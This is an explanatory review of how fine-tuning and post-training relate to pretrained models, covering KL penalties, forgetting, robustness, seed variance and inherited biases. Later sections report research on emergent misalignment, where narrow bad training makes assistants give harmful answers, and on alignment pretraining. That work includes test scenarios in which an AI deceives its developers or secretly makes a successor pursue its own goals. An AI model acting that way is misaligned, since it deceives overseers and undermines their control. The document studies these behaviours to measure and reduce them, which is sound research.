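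When all of a network's weights are fine-tuned, averaging the weights is not the same as averaging the outputs, and averaging the weights of two unrelated networks gives accuracy no better than chance. Averaging works here because accuracy stays high all along the line from θ₀ to θ₁. Wortsman and colleagues link this to the shared basin and leave open how the error on ImageNet relates to the error on shifted images. However, *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that after CLIP was fine-tuned in a different way, a middle value of α was no longer close to the best, and suggests that the fine-tuned weights may have left the basin.

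Wortsman and colleagues also tried a penalty on ‖θ − θ₀‖², the same idea as L2-SP, but no penalty strength matched the best results from averaging. Both methods keep the weights near CLIP's, so where the weights end up must matter as well as their distance from CLIP's. Accuracy on ordinary images doesn't show which weights will do well on shifted ones. Models fine-tuned with two different learning rates differed by 0.3 points in accuracy on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on the shifted sets.

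### What a KL penalty allows

Developers of language models more often limit the distance between outputs. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, training maximizes, for each training prompt,

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π₀),

where r(y) is the reward for response y and β is the strength of the penalty. In practice π₀ is often a model that has already learned to imitate example answers, but we can take it to be the pretrained model. The optimum has an exact form. Define

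π\*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β).

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z, and substituting this into J gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π = π\*. So the optimal probability of each response is its pretrained probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

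If one kind of response earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and β is 0.5, the probability of that kind is multiplied by e² ≈ 7.4 before rescaling. If the pretrained model gave it 10%, it rises to 0.739/(0.739 + 0.9), or about 45%. If the pretrained model gave it one chance in a million, it rises to only about 7 in a million. The reward is the same in both cases, so whether the behavior becomes common depends on its pretrained probability. Two responses with equal rewards also keep the same odds relative to each other as in the pretrained model.

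This depends heavily on β. At β = 0.05, the multiplier is e²⁰, about 485 million, and the probability of the one-in-a-million response rises to 99.8%. Training might never reach that probability in practice, because reinforcement learning strengthens only responses the model produces during training, and it would rarely produce this one.

The objective J also has terms only for prompts in the training set, so the model's behavior on other prompts depends on how the network generalizes. Suppose a logistic model shows some behavior on a prompt x with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)). Pretraining sets w = (−2.197, 0), which gives the behavior a 10% probability on the only training prompt, (1, 0). A reward of 1 with β = 0.5 raises its log odds by 2, which moves w₁ to −0.197 and the probability to 45%.

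On the unseen prompt (3, 0), the behavior rose from 0.14% before training to 36% after. The reverse KL is 0.41 on the training prompt and 1.70 on this unseen one. On another unseen prompt, (0, 1), nothing changed. The penalty worked as the developers intended on the training prompt, but that result did not show how the model would behave on the other two.

### Reinforcement learning without a penalty

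*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning often stays near its starting point even without a KL penalty. The formula for π\* suggests a possible reason. If the reward is 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones, then as β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the correct responses, which keep their pretrained proportions. Of all the distributions that are always correct, this one has the smallest KL(π‖π₀), equal to minus the logarithm of the pretrained model's probability of being correct.

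Shenfeld and colleagues prove that plain policy-gradient training, which samples responses from the model and strengthens the rewarded ones, converges to the always-correct model closest to the starting model. The proof relies on assumptions about the set of possible models that neural networks do not generally satisfy. Intuitively, though, training that only reweights what the model already produces will tend to favor correct answers that were already likely.

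The first test of this idea used a small network that labels handwritten digits. Any label of the right parity counts as correct, so an image of a 6 may be labeled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. In an example with invented numbers, the pretrained network gives each of the five even labels 16% on such an image and each odd label 4%. Reinforcement learning would ideally end at 20% for each even label, which is a reverse KL of −ln 0.8 = 0.22 from the pretrained network. Supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example answers, might use examples that label every even image 0. The resulting network would be just as accurate, but its reverse KL would be −ln 0.16 = 1.83.

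The real network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and the researchers measured forgetting as its loss of accuracy on these pictures after fine-tuning on digits alone. They collected about 500 runs and mid-training checkpoints for each method. A quadratic curve based on forward KL, measured only on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning fell on the same curve, and so did two arbitrary ways of labeling the examples. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58% of the variation, and measures of how much the network's internal activations had changed accounted for about the same.

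In the most informative test, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which perfectly accurate distribution was closest to the pretrained model's and drew training labels from it. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off between new-task accuracy and forgetting as reinforcement learning. The training method apparently affects forgetting through the distribution it leads to.

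The experiments on language models used Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, trained on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning used the same prompts, and reinforcement learning had no KL penalty. At similar accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left scores on six unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most sharply after training on mathematics. The two methods differed in the same way when a robot-control model learned to pick up a can and was tested on an old task, opening and closing drawers. In the language models, KL on the new task accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. Versions of Qwen with 7 and 14 billion parameters started out more capable but had the same trade-off between learning the new task and keeping old abilities under supervised fine-tuning.

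Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways that could explain this. It is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on its own responses, and it lowers the probability of wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions to separate the two effects. An on-policy method that ignored wrong answers behaved like ordinary reinforcement learning, and an offline method that used them behaved like supervised fine-tuning, so the advantage came from the on-policy data.

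Shenfeld and colleagues say they lack a mechanism to explain why KL measured on digits predicts forgetting about clothing. One clue is that the training steps that changed the outputs on digits most also tended to point more directly toward higher error on clothing (a larger cos ψ in the linear approximation). *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proposes a mechanism for a simple linear model with one-word answers. Training examples can all be correct and still share a style, such as always writing 0 for an even digit. Fitting that style can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers that the model learned earlier. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness avoids this in the idealized case, because it treats all correct answers alike.

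### Sparse updates and learning rates

Another explanation concerns how many weights change. Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of a network's weights, while supervised fine-tuning changes most of them. Leaving most weights exactly as they were after pretraining seems like it would preserve the model's behavior.

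Shenfeld and colleagues trace the sparsity in their models' updates to the number format. They trained in bfloat16, which stores too few digits to register small updates. For example, a weight of 1 plus an update of 0.001 rounds back to 1. When they repeated the training in a more precise format, the sparsity vanished and the models performed identically, so their performance did not depend on it.

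The claim about on-policy data has also been challenged. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, point out that comparisons of reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning change many things at once. They trained 1-billion-parameter Llama models to match the output probabilities of 8-billion-parameter teachers on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions, and varied only whether the teacher or the student generated the training responses.

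Forgetting depended mostly on the learning rate and little on the source of the responses. At a low learning rate, the students' average score on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. In a wider sweep of learning rates on the arithmetic task, students trained on the teacher's responses forgot slightly less in nearly every comparison. Sparsity also depended on the learning rate, with 85% to 90% of weights practically unchanged at the low rate and 52% to 60% at the high one.

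This is less of a contradiction than it looks. In Shenfeld and colleagues' account, on-policy data helps by steering the model toward a nearby solution when many solutions would work. A teacher's probabilities specify one solution, so on-policy data has little effect on which solution the model reaches. The learning-rate result is harder to explain. With one of their two training objectives, Piskorz and colleagues got about the same accuracy on the new task at both rates but very different amounts of forgetting. However, similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar output distributions, and the higher learning rate may also have moved the outputs further.

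Two other papers from 2026 report cases where distance and forgetting came apart:

- Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions. The model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier abilities than the one trained by supervised fine-tuning, despite a larger KL from the original model. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads (components that move information between words) in the circuit they had identified in the original model, against 52%.
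- *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compares a supervised run with an on-policy run in a small experiment. By a different measure of distance between output distributions, the two had drifted almost equally far, at 0.01093 and 0.01092. The supervised model retained 83% of its earlier performance and the on-policy model 95%.

Neither experiment is a clean test of the relationship that Shenfeld and colleagues found. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL on the older tasks instead of the new one, and they started reinforcement learning from a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. The other experiment didn't use KL to measure drift. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) notes that the theory behind RL's Razor concerns reverse KL, while measurements of forgetting often use forward KL. This mismatch matters less than it might seem, because reverse KL predicted forgetting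 nearly as well in the digit experiment, at 93%. The new results make it doubtful that one number can predict forgetting across every method and setting, but they leave the correlation within a given setup mostly intact.

### When more pretraining means a larger loss

Better pretrained models don't always give better fine-tuned ones, as we would expect them to if fine-tuned models inherit their robustness from pretraining. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found exceptions in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*. Their benchmark, ImageNet-RIB, uses eight shifted versions of ImageNet. They fine-tune a model on one version, test it on the other seven, and repeat this for each of the eight. The score is the average change in accuracy on the sets the model was not fine-tuned on.

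The table gives results for one vision transformer design with different pretraining data. Every model was also trained on ImageNet before the benchmark. The accuracies are averages calculated from the published figures.

| Pretraining data | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 42.7 | 44.0 | +1.3 |
| ImageNet-21k (14 million images) | 50.1 | 50.0 | −0.1 |
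| ImageNet-21k, with stronger data augmentation | 57.8 | 52.3 | −5.5 |
| OpenAI's CLIP data (400 million images) | 60.6 | 22.6 | −38.0 |
| LAION-2B (2 billion images) | 61.5 | 23.4 | −38.1 |

The two models that started out most robust ended up far less robust than the rest. Their higher starting point doesn't explain this, since the third model started only a few points lower and lost 5.5 points. CLIP's training method doesn't fully explain it either, because among smaller CLIP models used with caption-based classifiers, the loss grew with the amount of pretraining data, from 7.3 points for 100 million images to 23.8 for 400 million and 33.0 for 2 billion. When one of these models was pretrained on LAION-2B, fine-tuning it on photographs of cars cut its ImageNet accuracy from 66.6% to 6.8%. When the same model was pretrained on the set of 100 million, accuracy fell only from 52.5% to 43.9%.

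The size of the fine-tuning set matters a lot. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned a LAION-2B model on small subsets of ImageNet's training images, it lost accuracy on both ordinary ImageNet images and shifted ones. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on all of ImageNet and saw a loss of about 5 points.

The training settings matter even more. The results in the table come from a standard optimizer with a learning rate of 0.001. With the AdamW optimizer and a learning rate of 0.00001, the LAION-2B model lost 4.8 points instead of 38.1, which would leave it at about 57%, well above where the ImageNet model ended in the table. The CLIP datasets still ranked last on the benchmark with the gentler settings, so the pattern holds in a weaker form. But the collapse itself seems to have come from a learning rate that was too high for those models. A developer who checked only accuracy on the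 fine-tuning task might well have missed it.

Methods that hold the weights near their starting values varied in how much they helped the LAION-2B model. A penalty that protects the weights most important to earlier outputs reduced the loss of robustness to 12.5 points. With WiSE-FT, a model halfway back to its starting weights still lost 21.6 points, over a third of its robustness. Training the head first and then the whole model (LP-FT) barely helped, with a loss of 37.1 points. Hwang and colleagues also found that one layer in the middle of the network had changed unusually much. Freezing it increased the loss to 50.1 points, so restricting change in the most obvious place doesn't necessarily protect the rest of the network.

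Language models can show a milder version of the same problem. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared two checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters. After instruction tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. The paper attributes this to the weights becoming more sensitive as pretraining continues, so that any change to them, including fine-tuning, does more harm.

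In the linear approximation, this is the factor ‖∇f(x; θ₀)‖. If it grows with pretraining, a weight change that does little harm to one model can severely damage another. This may also have happened to the CLIP models, or their weights may have moved further. Their internal features changed more during fine-tuning than those of the other models, which fits either explanation.

### Cause or accompaniment?

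Correlations like Yang and Park's don't show whether staying close preserves behavior. Experiments that deliberately change the distance are better evidence, and in most of them reducing it helps. WiSE-FT moves a fine-tuned model back toward the pretrained weights without further training, which raises its accuracy on shifted images. In the digit experiment, drawing the example labels from the nearest correct distribution reduced forgetting. Lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting in both language models and CLIP, but this evidence is less direct because the learning rate also affects which solution training finds. Within one model and one method, then, staying close to the pretrained model seems to help preserve its behavior.

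A given distance from the pretrained weights does not guarantee a given amount of preservation. Returning all the way to θ₀ restores all of the pretrained behavior, but anywhere short of that, the effect on an unseen input also depends on the direction of the weight change and how sensitive the model is at that input. Both factors vary between models and between inputs, which is presumably why weight distance predicts forgetting so poorly. Because of them, a small update can also have wide effects, as when fine-tuning on one narrow task changes a language model's answers to unrelated questions. KL predicts forgetting better because it includes both factors for the prompts on which researchers measure it. Applying it to other prompts is extrapolation, which worked well across Shenfeld and colleagues' tasks but is not guaranteed to work.

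Nearly all of these experiments measure abilities, such as accuracy on benchmarks, and a model could keep its abilities while its dispositions changed. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) comes closer to measuring dispositions. It describes models that were trained on human preferences and then fine-tuned on mathematics problems, with settings from gentle to aggressive. Their safety and helpfulness scores both fell as KL divergence from the starting model grew. But much of their safe and helpful behavior presumably came from the preference training rather than pretraining. Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct had also been through post-training before Shenfeld and colleagues used it. An assistant that stays close to its starting point during fine-tuning therefore keeps the effects of all its earlier training, including post-training.

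## How much do models fine-tuned from the same weights still differ?

Models fine-tuned from the same weights on the same data often treat unfamiliar inputs differently, so the pretrained weights don't fully determine this behavior. Runs that differ only in their random seed can score almost identically on ordinary test data and very differently on one particular kind of sentence. Other behaviors, such as a model's overall pattern of reasoning biases, also vary between runs, but they vary more between pretrained models. A likely reason is that the seed matters most when a model is nearly tied between two answers.

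### One hundred fine-tunings of BERT

The strongest counterexample to the idea that pretraining determines behavior on unseen inputs comes from BERT, an early pretrained language model. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned one set of BERT weights 100 times on MNLI, a dataset for training models to decide whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Every run updated all the weights. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of the new classification head and the order of the training examples.

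On new MNLI pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They also mostly agreed on individual pairs, with any two models giving the same label 93.1% of the time on average. Of the 9,815 test pairs, there were 6,526 that every model got right and 526 that every model got wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that targets three shortcuts a model is likely to learn from MNLI. Each shortcut gives the right answer on some pairs and the wrong answer on others. Random guessing would score 50%.

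| Shortcut | Wrong inference it leads to | Accuracy where the shortcut is right (%) | Accuracy where the shortcut is wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: a premise entails anything made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 93–98 | 5–55 |
| Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken string of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 98–100 | 1–14 |
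| Constituent: a premise entails any complete clause or phrase in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 96–100 | 3–24 |

Accuracy was fairly stable across the 100 runs in five of the six categories, though in two of those five the models were consistently wrong. In the sixth category, where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%.

The ranges are wider for specific types of sentence. When the subject and object were swapped, as in asking whether "The doctor visited the lawyer" entails "The lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points. On sentences with an added phrase such as "behind the manager", it ranged from 4% to 76%. Even the steadier constituent category included a type that ranged from 14% to 70%. Passive sentences were an exception, with accuracy of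 at most 4% in every run.

This much variation could easily make a swap test's result misleading. With a standard deviation of 17 points, two single runs from the same weights would typically differ by about 17 × √2 ≈ 24 points on subject-object swaps. That is more than the effect of changing the pretrained model in the invented swap test on night photos. Averaging three runs per combination would reduce the typical chance difference to 14 points, and reducing it to 5 would take about 23 runs per combination.

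Agreement among all 100 runs doesn't show that a behavior comes from pretraining. The models shared their fine-tuning data as well as their pretrained weights, so their failure on passives could come from either.

### Separate basins for text classifiers

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss on MNLI has many equally attractive local minima, so small random differences determine which one a run reaches. That seems to conflict with Neyshabur and colleagues' finding that image networks fine-tuned from the same weights share a low-loss basin.

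Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, report that text classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights do not always end up in the same low-loss region. They fine-tuned models on MNLI and on two other tasks, recognizing duplicate questions and judging whether sentences are acceptable English. For some pairs of models, the loss rose to a high barrier along the straight line between their weights. On each task, the models formed clusters, and barriers separated the models in each cluster from all models outside it, but not from each other.

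The clusters also generalized differently. On MNLI, one cluster behaved under domain shift like a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, while another relied on syntactic heuristics. A bag-of-words model cannot distinguish "The doctor visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctor", so it would get every subject-object swap wrong. Some of the variation on HANS may therefore come from runs learning different rules, rather than learning the same rule more or less well.

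The two toy cat-and-dog classifiers disagreed within a single basin because their pretrained weights differed. The text classifiers, by contrast, show that fine-tuning can reach different basins from the same pretrained weights. Something other than those weights, such as the random seed, then determines which basin a run ends in.

### Repeating the pretraining

McCoy and colleagues guessed that their models would have varied even more if they had also repeated BERT's pretraining. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) made it possible to check this in *The MultiBERTs*. They pretrained BERT 25 times on the same text, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data, and then fine-tuned each of the 25 models five times on each task. The table shows how often two models with different fine-tuning seeds gave the same answer.

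| Test set | Same pretraining run (%) | Different pretraining runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 93.6 | 90.1 |
| HANS, pairs where the shortcuts are wrong | 88.3 | 81.9 |
| RTE, another entailment task | 74.3 | 73.0 |

On the HANS pairs, models disagreed 11.7% of the time if they shared their pretrained weights and 18.1% of the time if they didn't. Models with the same pretrained weights therefore still disagreed about two-thirds as often as models with different ones. The ratio was the same on ordinary MNLI pairs, where the rates were 6.4% and 9.9%. Repeating the pretraining thus added more disagreement on the unfamiliar HANS sentences, but not a larger share of the total. On RTE, where the models were right only about 65% of the time, nearly all the disagreement occurred even among models with the same pretrained weights.

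Sellam and colleagues got nearly the opposite result in a different test. They trained small classifiers on the features of each pretrained BERT to work out which person a pronoun refers to, then tested them on sentences about 60 occupations. They measured each classifier's gender bias as the correlation between how strongly it associates each occupation with one gender and the occupation's actual gender balance in the United States. Accuracy hardly varied, at 62.6% plus or minus 1.2, but the gender-bias scores ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7.

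Averaging the five classifiers for each pretraining run gave scores of 0.45 plus or minus 0.11. If pretraining made no difference, averages of five classifiers would vary by only 0.05. Assuming that both figures are standard deviations, we can estimate how much of the variation comes from pretraining. Let B be the variance between pretraining runs and W the variance between classifiers that share one. Then

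(B + W)/5 = 0.05² and B + W/5 = 0.11².

This gives B = 0.0120 and W = 0.0005, so pretraining would account for 96% of the variance between individual classifiers. Because the two published figures are rounded, the share could be anywhere from about two-thirds to nearly all.

However, these classifiers use BERT's features without changing them, which is closer to linear probing than to full fine-tuning and limits how much the runs could differ. The agreement rates on HANS are better evidence about full fine-tuning, and there the fine-tuning seed mattered more than the pretraining seed. The gap between pretraining runs also looked smaller when Sellam and colleagues trained 25 more classifiers on each of five pretrained models. The scores of four models moved closer together, but the fifth still clearly differed, with a gender-bias score of 0.57 compared with 0.37 for the model they tested it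 against.

Both experiments changed only the pretraining seed. Changing the pretraining text can also matter. Further pretraining on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns lowered the average gender-bias score from 0.42 to 0.26.

### Swapping instruction data between models

Cross-tuning makes a larger change by replacing the whole pretrained model. Itzhak and colleagues used it to trace the source of cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgment. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B separately on Tulu-2, a set of conversations between users and an assistant, and on Flan, a set of single questions and answers covering over 1,000 language tasks. Developers had originally used Tulu-2 for OLMo and Flan for T5. Three seeds per combination gave twelve models.

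They tested each model for 32 biases by comparing its answers to two versions of a question. To test for anchoring, for example, one version asks what share of a budget to allocate, and the other first asks whether the share should be more than 74%. For most of the biases, the score is

k(a₁ − a₂)/max(a₁, a₂),

where a₁ and a₂ are the answers to the neutral and the loaded version, and k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a human-like bias. A model that answers 40% to the neutral version and 60% to the loaded one would score −(40 − 60)/60 = 0.33.

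The table shows four of the biases, as the mean over three seeds with the lowest and highest seed in parentheses.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias on valid arguments (judging logic by whether the conclusion is believable) | −0.20 (−0.26 to −0.14) | −0.23 (−0.31 to −0.06) | 0.08 (0.06 to 0.10) | 0.10 (0.09 to 0.11) |
| Framing effect (answering differently when the wording changes but the facts do not) | 0.52 (0.32 to 0.66) | 0.47 (0.36 to 0.58) | 0.13 (0.04 to 0.22) | 0.11 (−0.06 to 0.29) |
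| Loss aversion (weighing losses more than equal gains) | 0.19 (0.12 to 0.31) | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | 0.17 (0.02 to 0.30) | −0.02 (−0.05 to 0.01) |
| Status quo bias (preferring things as they are) | −0.23 (−0.53 to 0.27) | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.03) | −0.02 (−0.06 to 0.04) | 0.19 (−0.01 to 0.52) |

In these runs, belief bias and the framing effect depend mostly on the pretrained model, while loss aversion depends mostly on the instruction data. Status quo bias depends mostly on the random seed, and its sign differs between seeds for OLMo trained on Tulu-2. With 32 biases and only three seeds, though, some biases will show each of these patterns by chance.

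Itzhak and colleagues assessed all the biases together by treating each model's 32 scores as a point in a 32-dimensional space. They checked whether the points grouped better by pretrained model or by instruction data, mainly using the silhouette score. If a is a model's average distance to the other models in its group and b is its average distance to the models in the other group, its silhouette is (b − a)/max(a, b). The average over all models is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 if models are about as close to the other group as to their own. They repeated the test with a separate score for each scenario in the questions instead of an average for each bias. They also compared both groupings with random ones and with those found by K-means, an algorithm that groups points without using labels.

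| Grouping | Silhouette, one score per bias | Silhouette, one score per scenario | Silhouette, Llama 2 and Mistral models |
|---|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| By K-means | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.089 |
| Random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

Grouping by pretrained model did better than grouping by instruction data every time, and its silhouette score was at least as high as that of K-means. K-means did slightly better on another measure of separation. Grouping by instruction data was still significantly better than chance on the scenario scores, so instruction data had some influence.

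All the silhouette scores are low, which means the groups of models are poorly separated. When each model was represented by one score per bias, models with different pretraining were only about 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining. Models with different instruction data were about 4% further apart than models with the same instruction data. Pretraining therefore had more influence than instruction data, but models with the same pretraining still differed a great deal.

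The last column of the table comes from six models that other groups had already fine-tuned, three built on Llama2-7B and three on Mistral-7B. Each was trained on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, another collection of conversations. The result is in the same direction, but six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect split by pretrained model would happen by chance one time in ten.

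### What cross-tuning leaves unresolved

To save computation, Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo and T5 with LoRA instead of updating every weight, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Both choices could make instruction data look less influential than it is. The original developers' fully fine-tuned versions give some idea of the effect. Their framing scores are 0.35 for OLMo and 0.44 for T5, so the large gap in the table shrinks and reverses. Their belief-bias scores are −0.32 and 0.50, a wider gap than in the LoRA models. Belief bias is therefore a much safer example than framing of a behavior that follows the pretrained model. The Llama 2 and Mistral models were fully fine-tuned, which makes LoRA less likely to explain the overall result.

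T5 is also larger than OLMo and has a different architecture, with separate parts for reading the input and writing the output. Llama 2 and Mistral differ in design as well. These experiments show that something about the checkpoint (the saved weights and their architecture) shapes the biases, but they don't show that the pretraining text does.

It is also unclear in what sense the biases were present before fine-tuning. Before instruction tuning, OLMo and T5 both scored close to zero on belief bias (0.04 and −0.03). Instruction tuning then moved them in opposite directions. Itzhak and colleagues propose that pretraining creates a latent bias that fine-tuning brings out. Pretrained models often follow test instructions poorly, which could hide a bias that was already there. Alternatively, the two architectures may respond differently to the same kind of training. The checkpoint influences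 the final behavior under either explanation, but the fine-tuned model inherits a bias only under the first.

### Comparing answers question by question

Some fine-tuning is much more disruptive. Training an assistant on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Its answers to some questions are far worse than its answers to others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) asked whether the pretrained model already gave worse answers to those same questions.

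The experiments used two Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on insecure code, risky financial advice, bad medical advice or answers to chemistry questions. A language model rated the harmlessness of 50 or 100 answers to each test question on a scale from 0 to 100. The narrow fine-tuning started from assistants that were already instruction-tuned, but the comparison was with the pretrained model from before that stage. Any correlation therefore had to persist through both Qwen's own post-training and the narrow fine-tuning.

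| Test questions | Fine-tuned models | Models with a significant correlation (p < 0.01) | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,414 general user questions | 5 | 60% | 0.30 |
| 320 questions about harmful topics | 7 | 86% | 0.30 |
| 24 questions from the first study of the effect | 16 | 0% | 0.28 |

The percentages are shares of models, so they indicate little about how strong the relationship is. An average correlation of 0.30 means that the pretrained model's scores account for only about 9% of the variation between questions. None of the results on the smallest set was significant, even though the correlation there is about as strong, because a correlation across 24 questions has to exceed about 0.51 to be significant. The threshold is about 0.14 for 320 questions and about 0.07 for 1,414.

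A strong correlation between a fine-tuned model's behavior and its pretrained model's could come from the questions, since almost any model may give more harmful answers to a question about weapons than to one about gardening. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the fine-tuned models with a pretrained model from a different family as a control. If that correlation were just as high, it would suggest that the original correlation reflects the questions rather than behavior inherited from the particular pretrained model.

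Zhang and colleagues also predicted the harmlessness scores from the models' internal activations on each question, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning. A simple linear method accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation, whether the activations came from the pretrained model or the instruction-tuned one. This relationship is stronger than the correlation between scores, but it is ambiguous in the same way, since activations also represent what the question is about. The fine-tuning data clearly mattered too. They point out that if the earlier model alone determined the scores, each question would get nearly the same score whichever dataset the assistant was trained on, and this did not happen.

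### Why some behaviors follow the run

In these experiments, the behaviors that depended on the pretrained checkpoint were mostly patterns across many situations, such as the profile over 32 biases or the gender-bias score over 60 occupations. Behaviors that varied between fine-tuning runs were mostly answers to one narrow type of question. Subject-object swaps are the clearest case, and status quo bias in OLMo may be another, because all its test questions use the same template.

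A simple model can explain this difference. Suppose a model answers a question correctly when its margin, the score for the right answer minus the score for the wrong one, is positive, and that the margins within a group of questions are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s. Accuracy is then Φ(m/s), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The value of m depends mostly on the pretrained weights and the fine-tuning data, and a little on the random seed. As an invented example, suppose the seed can move m by up to 1.2.

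- If the questions are nearly identical (s = 0.5) and m moves from −1.0 to 0.2, accuracy rises from 2% to 66%. This resembles the subject-object swaps.
- If the questions are just as similar but m moves from −3.6 to −2.4, accuracy stays at practically 0%. This resembles the passives.
- If the questions are varied (s = 5) and m moves from −1.0 to 0.2, accuracy rises only from 42% to 52%.

The same amount of randomness in fine-tuning can decide the outcome or have almost no effect. It decides the outcome when the questions are alike and the pretrained weights and fine-tuning data together leave the model almost evenly split between answers. A model that strongly favored one answer before fine-tuning can still give that answer in every run, unless the fine-tuning data favor a different one. Averaging over varied questions also hides much of the randomness, because the random seed changes the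 answers to only a few of them.

Some of the results fit this explanation. Models with the same pretrained weights disagreed most on RTE, where low accuracy suggests that many answers were close to a tie. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned one Qwen model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, and looked for pairs of runs in which one gave more harmless answers even though it had a lower training loss. The largest such advantage was 15.7 points on 24 of the questions about harmful topics but only 2.1 points on all 320, so most of the apparent difference between runs came from using few questions.

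This explanation remains a conjecture, and the separate clusters that Juneja and colleagues found are evidence against its simplest form, in which the seed only shifts the margins slightly. Different runs may instead learn different rules. Recording margins as well as answers in repeated runs would help to tell the two cases apart, because small random shifts should produce a smooth range of margins, whereas different rules should produce distinct groups.

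## Does conduct learned in pretraining survive post-training?

Some conduct learned in pretraining survives post-training, at least in small models answering two-choice questions. Cross-tuning swaps one whole pretrained model for another, so it can't show whether the pretraining text is what shapes later behavior. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, instead pretrained one network design several times and changed only the text about AI. The resulting models behaved very differently, and identical post-training removed only part of the difference. Tests on larger models have found narrower effects that are easier to override. Other researchers argue that post-trained models tend to revert toward their pretrained behavior, but most of their evidence has a simpler explanation.

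### Four models with different text about AI

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters. Tice and colleagues trained it on 500 billion tokens (word pieces) of web text and then on 50 billion more in midtraining, a last stretch of pretraining on better material. They made four versions:

- The unfiltered model got ordinary web text, including whatever it contained about AI.
- For the filtered model, a keyword blocklist removed most documents about AI, about 9% of the pretraining text, and other web documents took their place.
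- A third model got the unfiltered text plus synthetic stories, articles and papers in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and takes the harmful or deceptive option. These made up about 1% of the total.
- A fourth got the same amount of synthetic text in which the AI takes the good option, often after considering the bad one.

The test has 4,174 questions, each a scenario with two options. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly make it pursue the model's own goals. A language model wrote the questions from material on AI safety. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles, the researchers generated thousands of matching synthetic documents. They generated none for the 1,503 questions based on textbooks, so these questions test whether the models learned more than the answers to particular scenarios.

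The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. The two columns on the right give results on the article questions after post-training, first with no system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) and then with one telling the model that it is a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Pretraining text | Before, article questions (%) | Before, textbook questions (%) | After, no system prompt (%) | After, with the prompt (%) |
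|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 35 | 34 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 31 | 28 |
| Misalignment added | 51 | 40 | 27 | 21 |
| Alignment added | 9 | 6 | 13 | 9 |

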